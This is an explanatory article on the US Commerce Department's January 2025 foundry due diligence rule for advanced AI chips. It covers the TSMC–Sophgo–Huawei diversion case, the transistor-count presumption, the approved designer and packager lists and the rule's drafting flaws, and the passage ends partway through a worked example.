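# The January 2025 US foundry due diligence rule for advanced AI chips

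## How controlled AI chips could be ordered from foundries, 2022 to 2024

The foundry due diligence rule is a US export regulation of 16 January 2025 for companies that manufacture or package advanced chips designed by other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, wrote it to stop Chinese buyers from having powerful AI chips made abroad through intermediaries that understate what a design can do. Manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip until a trusted designer or a transistor count shows otherwise. The rule amended BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out when goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States or, in some cases, to move between or within other countries. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect before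 the agency had considered public comments.

### From design to finished processor

Most companies that design AI chips own no chip factory. They send a layout file of their design to a foundry, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's biggest contract chipmaker. The foundry makes the circuits on silicon wafers, each of which yields many separate pieces called dies. The foundry, or an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company hired by the designer, then mounts each die in a package, connects it and tests it. For most leading AI processors, this also means placing one or more dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. The finished processor goes to the designer or to the designer's customer, who builds it into servers.

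A foundry knows a die's exact size and manufacturing process, but it may not know how fast the finished processor will run, what else will be in the package, or who will end up with it.

Under the foreign direct product rule, US law can apply to such a chip even when a Taiwanese company makes it in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. When revising its chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Testing equipment counts. TSMC's Taiwan factories fall within reach of the controls because their production lines contain US technology, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report.

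Whether the rule applies depends on the origin of the equipment and on where the chip is going, or to whom. For AI chips, the 2023 version covers shipments to a list of countries, and shipments anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China). Separate versions cover companies on the BIS Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, is on that list, and since 2020 the rule has barred foundries that use US technology from making chips for it without a licence.

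### The limits of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for exports to China of chips above a set level of performance, under a new entry in its control list, 3A090. A year later it rewrote the entry, having learned that some chips outside the original limits could train AI models almost as well as the ones inside them. The new text, in force from 17 November 2023, rests on two measures:

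- Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.
- Performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets by convention count each of these as two operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the largest input to the multiplication. A chip that supports several bit lengths gets the highest score it can reach at any of them. The applicable die area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes.

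Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips. A chip falls under it if its total processing performance is 4800 or more, for instance 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. A chip also falls under it if its total processing performance is 1600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining a larger number of smaller ones. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 2400 and 400 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.0, which puts it under 3A090.a. With 500 square millimetres, its density would be 4.8, and it would fall under the less strict 3A090.b, for which exporters could use a licence exception after notifying BIS. The entry does not cover chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres and have a total processing performance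 below 4800. The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to a wider group of countries, because BIS was worried about transshipment and about Chinese firms buying through foreign subsidiaries.

This works reasonably well for a finished product with a datasheet. BIS told exporters to assume that the peak rate was the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. A foundry with a new order has only the customer's description of the design, so a customer who wanted to evade the limits could understate the peak rate.

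### Red Flag 19

BIS recognised this problem in 2023 and added a warning sign for foundries to the EAR's numbered list of "red flags", which are circumstances that should make an exporter suspicious. A company that encounters a red flag must investigate the end use, end user and destination, but the red flag does not itself ban the export. If the company cannot resolve the doubt, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

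Red Flag 19 applied to foundries producing at an advanced-node facility for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. If the foundry knew that the chip or the assembly around it would contain both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, it had to treat the order as suspect, whatever the customer said about performance.

The foundry could count transistors in two ways. It could multiply the die's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process, which tends to overstate the number, so a result under 50 billion could be trusted. For close cases, it could run standard design-checking tools on the layout file. If the foundry knew that several dies would go into one package, it had to add their counts together, but only for the dies it was making itself.

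By January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that the 50-billion-transistor red flag was not enough. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the text of the foundry rule, BIS first conceded that 50 billion was the wrong number. Chips with fewer transistors can meet the 3A090 thresholds, and the red flag did not help foundries check customers' claims about those chips.

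The second gap opened after the die left the foundry. BIS described a customer who orders a chip just under the transistor limit and then hires an OSAT company to build it into a package that exceeds the performance thresholds. Two of the 2400-point dies from the example above make a 4800-point processor when packaged together. If each has 30 billion transistors, neither raises the red flag by itself, and the foundry has to count their transistors together only if it knows they will share a package. The memory condition has a similar weakness, since HBM is added to the processor only during packaging.

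Even a foundry that packaged and tested chips itself could be unaware of their true performance. Contracts might forbid it to analyse a customer's confidential design file, and BIS accepted that performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway. A designer who misstated a chip's performance therefore had a fair chance of being believed.

Red Flag 19 left another gap because it covered only orders from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A front company in Singapore, for example, would not have met that description if the foundry did not know it had a Chinese parent. BIS reported "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through such intermediaries and shell companies. It responded by relying on facts that manufacturers can verify themselves. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can work out a chip's transistor count with the packager.

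### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

BIS wrote in the same document that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical". The best-known case had become public three months earlier.

In October 2024 news broke that TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC. Li reported in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC had already alerted the US Commerce Department after receiving a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Huawei processor. Taiwan's economic ministry said TSMC had shipped nothing to the client concerned since 11 October, according to an AFP report carried by Fortune as *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). The ministry also said the client was an old one whose contract predated the 2020 restrictions.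 If so, the client was not a shell company set up to place these orders.

The ministry did not know the client's name. A few days later, Reuters reported that it was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining equipment maker Bitmain. The report, quoted by The Edge Malaysia, cited two people familiar with the matter. Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, and TSMC had suspended its shipments to Sophgo. Reuters could not determine how the die had got from Sophgo to Huawei.

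All three companies denied wrongdoing. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said, in BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies latest AI processors were made by TSMC* (2024), that it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions took effect and that it "has never launched the 910B chip". Sophgo said it had obeyed all laws and had never had a business relationship with Huawei. TSMC's and Huawei's statements about supply could both be literally true if an intermediary placed the orders. Sophgo's statement is harder to reconcile with the matching design, though there could have been another company between it and Huawei.

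Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies to the Sophgo design, and thought that they had probably gone to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* gave a lower figure of roughly two million dies, enough for about a million dual-die processors. Neither number comes from TSMC or the US government. It is also unclear how many of the dies TSMC made before the performance limits of 2022 and 2023 existed. The timing matters for sales to Sophgo as a customer in its own right, but hardly matters for chips that went to Huawei, since the restrictions on supplying Huawei were older. Heim thought TSMC should not have made an AI design like this one for any company headquartered in China, given the danger of diversion.

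In November 2024, before issuing a new regulation, the Commerce Department sent TSMC an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without the usual rule-writing. According to an unnamed source in The Hindu's *U.S. ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* (2024), also a Reuters report, the letter covered China-bound chips of 7-nanometre or more advanced design that power AI accelerators and graphics processors. TSMC told the affected customers that shipments would stop on 11 November. The order affected many companies besides Sophgo and was partly meant to give the US time to find out whether others were passing chips to Huawei. The department had sent similar letters to Nvidia and AMD in 2022 and later turned those restrictions into general rules.

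TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's later Ascend 910C, Bloomberg Government reported in October 2025 (*Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*). This does not prove that deliveries continued after October 2024, because Huawei could have been using stockpiled dies.

In April 2025 Claims Journal carried a report that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that a fine could reach $1 billion or more. The report's sources based the figure on a provision allowing fines of up to twice the value of the offending transactions, which implies at least $500 million of orders. For comparison, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who took charge of export controls in March 2025, had told senators at his nomination hearing that the reports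 of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern". The normal first step toward a penalty would be a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. No such letter, settlement or fine appears to have become public by early December 2026. TSMC said it was cooperating with the department and has since warned that export violations by itself or its business partners could bring investigations and penalties.

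### The Entity List additions of January 2025

On the day the foundry rule appeared, BIS put 16 companies on the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore. (*US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (Freifeld, 2025) gives a total of 27, which includes a separate set of listings announced at the same time.) Eight of the 16 have Sophgo or Sophon in their main name or an alias, including offices in Beijing, Qingdao, Wuhan, Wuxi and Xiamen and a subsidiary in Singapore. The other eight include Quliang Electronics, in the Chinese province of Fujian, and PowerAir, the second company listed under Singapore.

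Suppliers now need a licence to send any of the 16 listed entities anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The foreign direct product rule also applies, so the licence requirement covers chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan as well as goods from the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the same reasons for listing each company. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says the companies help develop advanced chips that further China's advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance, supply Chinese public security bodies, and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". The last phrase is more careful than most of the press coverage because it stops short of a finding that Sophgo had passed TSMC's dies to Huawei. The BIS press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors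 to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), was blunter about motive and described the newly listed companies as acting "at the behest of Beijing" to help China make its own advanced chips.

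## The January 2025 test: a presumption and a transistor count

The foundry rule presumes that every advanced logic chip is suspect, whoever ordered it, whereas Red Flag 19 had made only certain orders suspect. BIS put this test in Note 1 to 3A090.a, which lists the only kinds of evidence that can overcome the presumption.

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies until 31 January to comply. Shipments already aboard a carrier on that day could continue under the old terms if they were completed by 3 March. BIS also exempted items if, in the previous twelve months, it had released them from a licence requirement imposed by individual notice. That wording fits the "is informed" letter sent to TSMC in November 2024, although the rule names no company. The rule also widened the definition of advanced DRAM and added controls on items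 that improve deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. Neither change affects the test for logic chips.

### Which chips and which companies

The presumption applies to every "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", meaning a logic chip made at the 16/14 nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. Chipmakers name their own processes, and the names no longer match any measured length, so BIS tied the node threshold to a chart of node ranges in a 2016 industry roadmap. Logic chips with non-planar transistors are covered whatever the manufacturer calls the process.

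The definition has no performance threshold, so it covers the processors in recent phones, laptops and network switches as well as AI accelerators. It does not cover memory chips.

Only foundries and OSAT companies have to make the presumption. A designer or distributor that sells the finished chip classifies it by its actual performance, as before. BIS also left out chips that a manufacturer ships as part of a computer or electronic assembly classified under certain other entries. In practice, the test applies mostly when a foundry sends chips to their designer or to a packaging company, which was the last point at which TSMC could have stopped the dies made to Sophgo's design.

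### What the manufacturer must presume

The manufacturer has to presume that the chip meets the performance thresholds of 3A090.a and that it is designed or marketed for data centres. The second presumption rules out the exemption, in Note 2 to the same entry, for non-data-centre chips with a total processing performance below 4800. Without that presumption, a customer could take an AI chip out of the entry altogether by describing it as a processor for cars or games. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, singles out this exemption to explain why the presumption is "a big deal". The presumption also rules out certain licence exceptions that exporters can otherwise use for chips above 4800 that are not meant for data centres.

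A manufacturer that cannot overcome the presumption must meet every licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, though this is not a ban. Three days before the foundry rule, BIS had released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended the licence requirement for these chips to the whole world. A Taiwanese foundry could therefore need a US licence to send wafers of an ordinary phone chip to a packager in Malaysia, or even to one in Taiwan, because the requirement also covers transfers within a country. The framework had created two licence exceptions that might have helped, but the foundry rule limited their use for 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorized designers.

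BIS expected few transactions to lead to a licence application, and estimated that the rule would add 375 applications a year. It reasoned that designers headquartered in Taiwan and a list of mostly allied countries, who could qualify for the first exemption below, accounted for "the vast majority" of foundries' revenue.

The January document's licence table also contained a mistake. It applied the worldwide requirement to all of entry 3A090 "except 3A090.a", which exempted the chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about. BIS corrected the line, effective 11 February 2025, so that the requirement applied to 3A090.a. Another section of the EAR had already stated the requirement correctly, so the mistake probably made little practical difference.

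From 31 January, a manufacturer needed a licence to send a presumed AI chip anywhere in the world. Where Note 1 did not apply, for instance when a designer sold its own finished AI processor, BIS said in the correction that the existing requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 remained in effect. Because of this timing, an unverified phone chip shipped by a foundry to a country outside those groups could temporarily face stricter rules than a confirmed AI accelerator shipped there by its designer.

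### Three ways out

The easiest way to overcome the presumption is with evidence from the chip's designer. The manufacturer can rely on a datasheet, or another attestation of total processing performance and performance density, from an approved or authorized designer if it shows that the chip is outside 3A090.a. US agencies have vetted the approved designers and named them in the regulations. Authorized designers qualify for a limited time, based on where they are headquartered and their agreement to reporting. BIS (2026) moved the cut-off for this status from April 2026 to the end of that year.

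BIS's preamble to the rule suggests at one point that the designer's status is enough, but Note 1 also requires the attestation. Nobody has to count transistors, so a trusted designer can order a chip with 100 billion of them if its performance figures are low enough.

The designer's attestation is for chips that the presumption covers but that do not exceed the thresholds. An approved designer cannot give it for a chip that exceeds them, so that chip stays in 3A090.a and the foundry needs a licence or an exception. One exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets the foundry supply private companies that are neither located nor headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, if the purpose is to develop, produce or store such chips.

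If the designer has neither status, the foundry can package the die itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attest that the finished package's transistor count is below a limit. BIS reasoned that a foundry that does its own packaging knows what is in the package and need not rely on the customer's word. Another law firm summary, WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, points out that there is no list of approved foundries, as there is for designers and packagers, so any foundry can make the attestation.

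The remaining option is for an approved OSAT company to package the chip and make the same attestation, with the same limits. Here BIS set no condition on where the packaging takes place and relied on its vetting of the company. Foundries that use outside packagers ship the dies before they are packaged, so the packager may have to attest to a product it has not yet assembled.

An OSAT company that is not on the list cannot give the attestation. If a designer with neither status hires such a company, the foundry cannot overcome the presumption, even for a chip with two billion transistors. Outside these three routes, Note 1 expressly prohibits relying on statements from the end user or anyone else.

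Under BIS's original rule, neither packaging route depended on who designed the chip, so a small Chinese design firm could use either, subject to other controls such as the Entity List. The November 2026 rule made both routes depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Limits of 30, 35 and 40 billion

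Whether the foundry or an approved OSAT company does the packaging, the limits are the same:

- Below 30 billion transistors for any package.
- Below 35 billion for a package without high-bandwidth memory, if the shipment is completed in 2027.
- Below 40 billion for a package without high-bandwidth memory, if the shipment is completed in 2029 or later.

BIS did not explain the increases. A likely reason is that ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed limit would catch more of them every year. The limit for packages with high-bandwidth memory stays at 30 billion transistors indefinitely. Under Red Flag 19, a chip without this memory raised no suspicion at any size, but under the new test it only gets a somewhat higher limit, and not before 2027.

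The rule sets no special limit for 2028. Read literally, it limits a package without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion transistors in 2027, 30 billion in 2028 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS almost certainly meant the 35 billion limit to last two years, since there is no obvious reason for a one-year dip. But the wording is "completed in 2027" in the preamble, in both packaging paragraphs of Note 1 and in the reprint that came with the February correction, so a foundry planning shipments for 2028 can safely rely only on the 30 billion figure.

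The last paragraph of Note 1 has a worse drafting problem. It covers what manufacturers must presume if they have no attestation from an approved designer. Under the preamble's version, they must presume that a chip is controlled if it is going into a package "exceeding" the limit, or if neither the foundry nor an approved OSAT company can confirm the count. The regulatory text has "below 30 billion transistors" instead of "exceeding". Read literally, it would apply the presumption to chips in packages under the limit, which contradicts the two packaging routes set out above it. It also leaves out authorized designers, although the same note accepts their attestations a few paragraphs earlier. BIS reprinted the paragraph in February without fixing it. Only the preamble's version fits the rest of the note.

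### Working out the count

The calculation has two steps:

- Approximated transistor count of a die = transistor density of the process × die area in square millimetres.
- Aggregated approximated transistor count = the sum of these figures for all the advanced logic dies in the finished package.

The density is the maximum number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, so the estimate is often too high. As under Red Flag 19, a manufacturer whose estimate is just over the limit can count the transistors from the layout file instead. Memory dies don't count toward the total, and neither do logic dies made on older planar processes.

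Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre, a figure chosen for this example and not taken from the rule. A 200 mm² die then holds 18 billion transistors and passes. A package with two of these dies holds 36 billion and fails, so the test catches the repackaging trick that BIS had described. A single 380 mm² die holds 34.2 billion. It fails in 2026, and it passes in 2027 only if the package has no high-bandwidth memory.

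| Package, at an assumed 90 million transistors per mm² | Count | 2025–2026 | 2027 | 2028 (literal reading) | 2029 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 200 mm² die, with or without high-bandwidth memory | 18 billion | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One 380 mm² die, without high-bandwidth memory | 34.2 billion | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| One 380 mm² die, with high-bandwidth memory | 34.2 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
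| Two 200 mm² dies, without high-bandwidth memory | 36 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Two 200 mm² dies, with high-bandwidth memory | 36 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The layout file could change some of these results. If it showed that the 380 mm² die contained 29 billion transistors, the package would pass in every year, with or without the memory.

Because the quick method uses only density and area, the transistor limit is in effect a limit on silicon area, and it is tighter for newer processes. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up 333 mm², and at twice that density they take up 167 mm². At 30 million per square millimetre, a plausible figure for the oldest processes covered, they take up 1,000 mm², which is more than the roughly 858 mm² that a standard lithography machine can expose at once. A single-die chip at that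 density would almost certainly pass the test, but a package of several dies could fail it.

### Why BIS chose these measures, and what they miss

BIS said it wanted to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules", which companies had been requesting since the 2022 controls. Node and transistor count fit that aim because the foundry and the packager can establish both without relying on the customer. Performance is harder to check because of the confidentiality contracts and because it is difficult to judge from a design file.

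The same contracts could also stop a foundry from counting transistors in the layout file. It would then have to multiply transistor density by area, which gives an overestimate. With permission, counting transistors is fairly mechanical. To estimate peak performance, the foundry would also have to work out which circuits do the arithmetic, and at what precision and clock speed.

A transistor count is a poor substitute for performance because two dies with the same number of transistors can perform very differently. One designer may use most of a die for arithmetic units, while another may use most of it for cache memory, general-purpose cores and connections to other devices.

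The test can therefore be too strict. A server processor with 60 billion transistors, most of them in cache, exceeds the transistor limit even if it is useless for training AI models. If its designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs a licence to ship it.

The transistor limit can also be too lenient. A 250 mm² die at the same assumed density has 22.5 billion transistors, well below the limit. If it performs 100 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, its total processing performance is 1600 and its performance density is 6.4. The performance density threshold is 5.92, so a data-centre chip with these figures belongs in 3A090.a. BIS wrote that a package below the applicable limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of the orders foundries receive, but BIS published no calculation with the rule to support that claim or to show how it arrived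 at 30 billion.

Legally, passing the count removes only the presumption. The 250 mm² chip would still be a 3A090.a chip, and a foundry that knew its real performance would have to treat it as one. But a foundry that relies on the count may never learn the chip's real performance.

The count also covers only the transistors within a single package. Two of the 18-billion-transistor dies fail if they share a package, but pass if the buyer has them packaged separately and connects them on a circuit board. The connection would normally be slower, so the resulting AI system would be worse but still usable. When BIS restricted the packaging routes in November 2026, the Korean trade reporter 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, described the target as Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that split up transistor counts to stay under the limit and then order AI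 chips from Korean and Taiwanese foundries.

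## Approved and authorized companies: lists, applications and reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security named 33 approved designers and 24 approved OSAT companies in the January 2025 rule. A foundry can rely on the designers' performance figures and the OSAT companies' transistor counts.

### The two lists

| Main base | Approved designers | Approved OSAT companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips and storage: Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Broadcom, Marvell, Texas Instruments, Micron, Analog Devices, Cerebras, Western Digital. Other technology: Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Tesla, Block. Aerospace and defence: Boeing, Raytheon, L3Harris, Honeywell, BAE Systems, Inc. | Amkor, Intel, IBM, GlobalFoundries, QP Technologies |
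| Taiwan | MediaTek, Realtek | TSMC, ASE, UMC, Powertech, Sigurd, Ardentec, Giga Solution, Micro Silicon Electronics, Raytek |
| South Korea | None | Samsung, SFA Semicon, Nepes, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Steco |
| Japan | Sony, Mitsubishi Group | Shinko Electric |
| Europe | NXP (Netherlands), Infineon (Germany), Nokia (Finland) | None |
| Elsewhere | None | KESM (Malaysia), Fabrinet (Thailand), HT Micron (Brazil) |

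Twenty-six of the designers are American, counting BAE Systems, Inc., the US arm of a British defence group. None is from mainland China or South Korea, although South Korea's Samsung, an approved packager, designs its own phone processors. Most of the packagers are Asian, including nine from Taiwan and six from South Korea.

The entries are bare names, without addresses or subsidiaries. That leaves some doubt about "Mitsubishi Group", which is a family of separately run companies.

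Several approved packagers are also foundries, and their listing lets them attest to packages of dies made by another foundry as well as their own. 이 reported that chipmakers had used the approved packagers as a "fast track" for orders from design firms in third countries.

BIS compiled the packager list by looking for companies outside Macau and Country Group D:5 that already handled advanced logic chips. It then vetted each one with other agencies, using public and government information. For designers, the agencies considered factors such as export licensing history, doubts about ownership and how long the company had been buying advanced chips. BIS planned to contact the listed companies to make sure they kept complying.

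Both lists were unchanged in the regulations in force on 7 December 2025, almost eleven months after BIS opened them to applicants. BIS mentions no additions or removals in the summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of its November 2026 rule, but it does name Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil there among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Each of these three countries is the main base of an approved packager, though BIS did not accuse the companies of anything.

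### Joining a list

A company applies by emailing BIS a request for an advisory opinion, which is normally a written answer to a question about how the regulations apply. The company must describe its ownership, its subsidiaries and any ties to governments or armed forces, and list the advanced logic chips it expects to design or package, with their performance specifications and intended uses. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a certification, and the company must agree to keep records and let US officials inspect its premises.

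Applicants must have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so. BIS's preamble describes a narrower group, designers planning a 3A090.a chip and packagers planning to handle one, but the regulation itself contains no such limit. The preamble's description would exclude a designer of ordinary phone processors, even though that designer may need approved status to show that its chips are not 3A090.a chips.

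Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join either list. BIS excluded them because it thought they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. The exclusion covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, but not an independent Singaporean company.

The End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies as needed, decides. It follows the procedure for "validated end-users", foreign companies that the United States has vetted in advance to receive certain goods without individual licences. The committee may consider:

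- whether the applicant has engaged only in appropriate end uses
- its compliance with US export controls
- its ability to meet the conditions of being listed
- its safeguards against misuse and diversion of computing resources
- its relationships with US and foreign companies
- whether officials should visit before approving it.

The committee also considers the export controls of the applicant's home country and that country's support for multilateral control regimes. None of these factors has a published weight or pass mark, and the committee may consider others. One factor, a long history of buying advanced chips, appears only in the preamble and may be hard for a young company to meet.

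Applicants and listed companies must promptly tell the committee about any material change. If a listed company changes its name or comes under new control, it must ask BIS to modify its entry, and a change of ownership triggers a new review against all the criteria. A company that can no longer meet the conditions must ask to leave the list. BIS can also suspend or revoke a listing, wholly or in part, and any agency on the committee can propose a removal.

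A refusal creates no new licence requirement. The company can still receive BIS licences and apply again, so a refusal is much milder than an Entity List designation. But a refused designer cannot use approved status to vouch for its chips, and a refused packager cannot attest to a transistor count.

### Authorized status and its deadline

BIS created authorized status for designers it had not yet vetted. A designer qualifies if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in a Country Group A:1 or A:5 country, is not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and has no ultimate parent headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also agree to give the foundry information that the foundry will pass to BIS.

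Country Group A:1 consists of most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. A:5 is a list of close US partners that largely overlaps with it. Together, on BIS's December 2025 list, they cover 40 countries:

- the United States, Canada, Mexico and Argentina
- every EU member except Cyprus and Malta
- the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Türkiye
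- Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

Singapore and Israel are in neither group, so a designer headquartered there cannot be authorized, although it can apply for the approved list. BIS argued that companies in the eligible places were generally less likely to misstate a chip's specifications. The location of a company's headquarters is a fairly rough proxy for honesty, and a Chinese buyer could also try to set up a front company in one of the eligible places.

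Until the deadline, a designer that met these conditions did not have to apply for anything. BIS originally set the deadline for 13 April 2026. Six days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS estimated that the extension would lead to 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers.

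That date appears unchanged as of early December 2026. Neither BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule's changes mentions a new date.

To be authorized after the deadline, a designer must also have applied for approved status, and its authorization ends 180 days after it applies. ArentFox Schiff reads the provision the same way. The rule itself sets no deadline for the committee's decision, so a designer could lose its authorization while still waiting for an answer.

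The wording also favours late applicants. A designer that applied on 1 June 2026 would use up its 180 days on 28 November, so it would lose authorized status as soon as the deadline passed unless the committee had approved it. One that applied on 31 December would keep the status until 29 June 2027.

BIS probably didn't intend this. In the introduction to the April extension, BIS wrote that applications "must be received by December 31, 2026", after which applicants may be considered authorized for 180 days. That suggests that the 180 days start at the deadline for all applicants, and that anyone who applies later gets no authorized status. But BIS changed only the dates in Note 1, which still allows later applications and counts the 180 days from the day of submission. It is also unclear whether a refused designer could get another 180 days by reapplying.

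### The foundry's questions and reports

For each authorized designer, the foundry must complete a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions, all phrased so that "yes" is the worrying answer. They fall into four groups:

- **Legitimacy:** whether the company lacks a website, has an invalid address or an email address outside its own domain, shares an address with a military facility, or is contradicted by corporate records.
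- **Screening:** whether its name, address or senior staff match an entry on the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties.
- **Related parties:** whether any parent, subsidiary, ultimate beneficial owner or other party to the transaction has a link to Macau, a D:5 country or the screening list.
- **The transaction:** whether the order is too big for the company, the price is above the market rate, a freight forwarder is the final destination, or an uninvolved party in a third country is paying.

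A deal can still go ahead after a "yes" answer. The foundry can investigate and record how it resolved the doubt, but an unresolved "yes" is a red flag. Some legitimate companies will answer "yes" at least once. For example, a Dutch designer with a sales subsidiary in Shanghai must answer "yes" to the question about its corporate family, even though it has no Chinese parent.

The questions cover the customer and the deal, but not the chip's speed. The foundry still depends on the designer's datasheet for that.

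Each quarter the foundry sends BIS the form, along with the designer's name, address and contact person and the name, model number (if known) and quantity of each chip it sold to that designer. The report doesn't have to include the datasheet, the transistor count or the eventual buyer. Foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers, though BIS kept the option to require reports later.

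The rule is not entirely clear about which chips foundries must report. It requires reports on chips that are, or are presumed to be, 3A090.a chips, but an authorized designer's datasheet can remove that presumption. The preamble, however, treats reporting as a condition of using the datasheet, so a cautious foundry would also report chips for which a datasheet has removed the presumption.

The dates are also inconsistent. The first report was due on 31 May 2025, for a period that began on 31 January according to the preamble and on 15 January, a day before the rule took effect, according to the regulation. The preamble and the regulation also disagree on most of the later due dates:

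| Sales period | Due date in the preamble | Due date in the regulation (30 days after the period) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May to 31 July | 31 August | 30 August |
| 1 August to 31 October | 30 November | 30 November |
| 1 November to 31 January | 28 February | 2 March (1 March in a leap year) |
| 1 February to 30 April | 31 May | 30 May |

BIS estimated that the rule's new requests and reports would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which seems optimistic if a foundry has to check corporate records and resolve suspicious answers.

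### Licence exceptions for chip production

Designer status also matters for chips that actually exceed the 3A090.a thresholds, because BIS had limited two licence exceptions to chips from approved and authorized designers.

The Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception covered shipments to companies located and headquartered in 19 listed places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception lets a foundry, for example, send an approved designer's AI processors to a packager in an eligible country if the final customers are outside Macau and Country Group D:5. Anyone using it must be able to account for the chips entering and leaving each facility, and must update the records at least every six months. A third exception, for small quantities of computing power, had no condition about the designer.

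All three came from the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. But the framework remained in the regulations, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in its mid-2026 review. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of it, including some licence exceptions, but kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster. Artificial Intelligence Authorization was almost certainly among the exceptions removed.

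### A Dutch start-up before and after the deadline

Suppose a company in Eindhoven with 20 employees and no Chinese parent designs an image-processing chip for factory cameras. TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan on a 7-nanometre process, and a small Malaysian company that is not on BIS's list packages them. The finished chip has 20 billion transistors and a total processing performance of 900, well below the 3A090.a thresholds.

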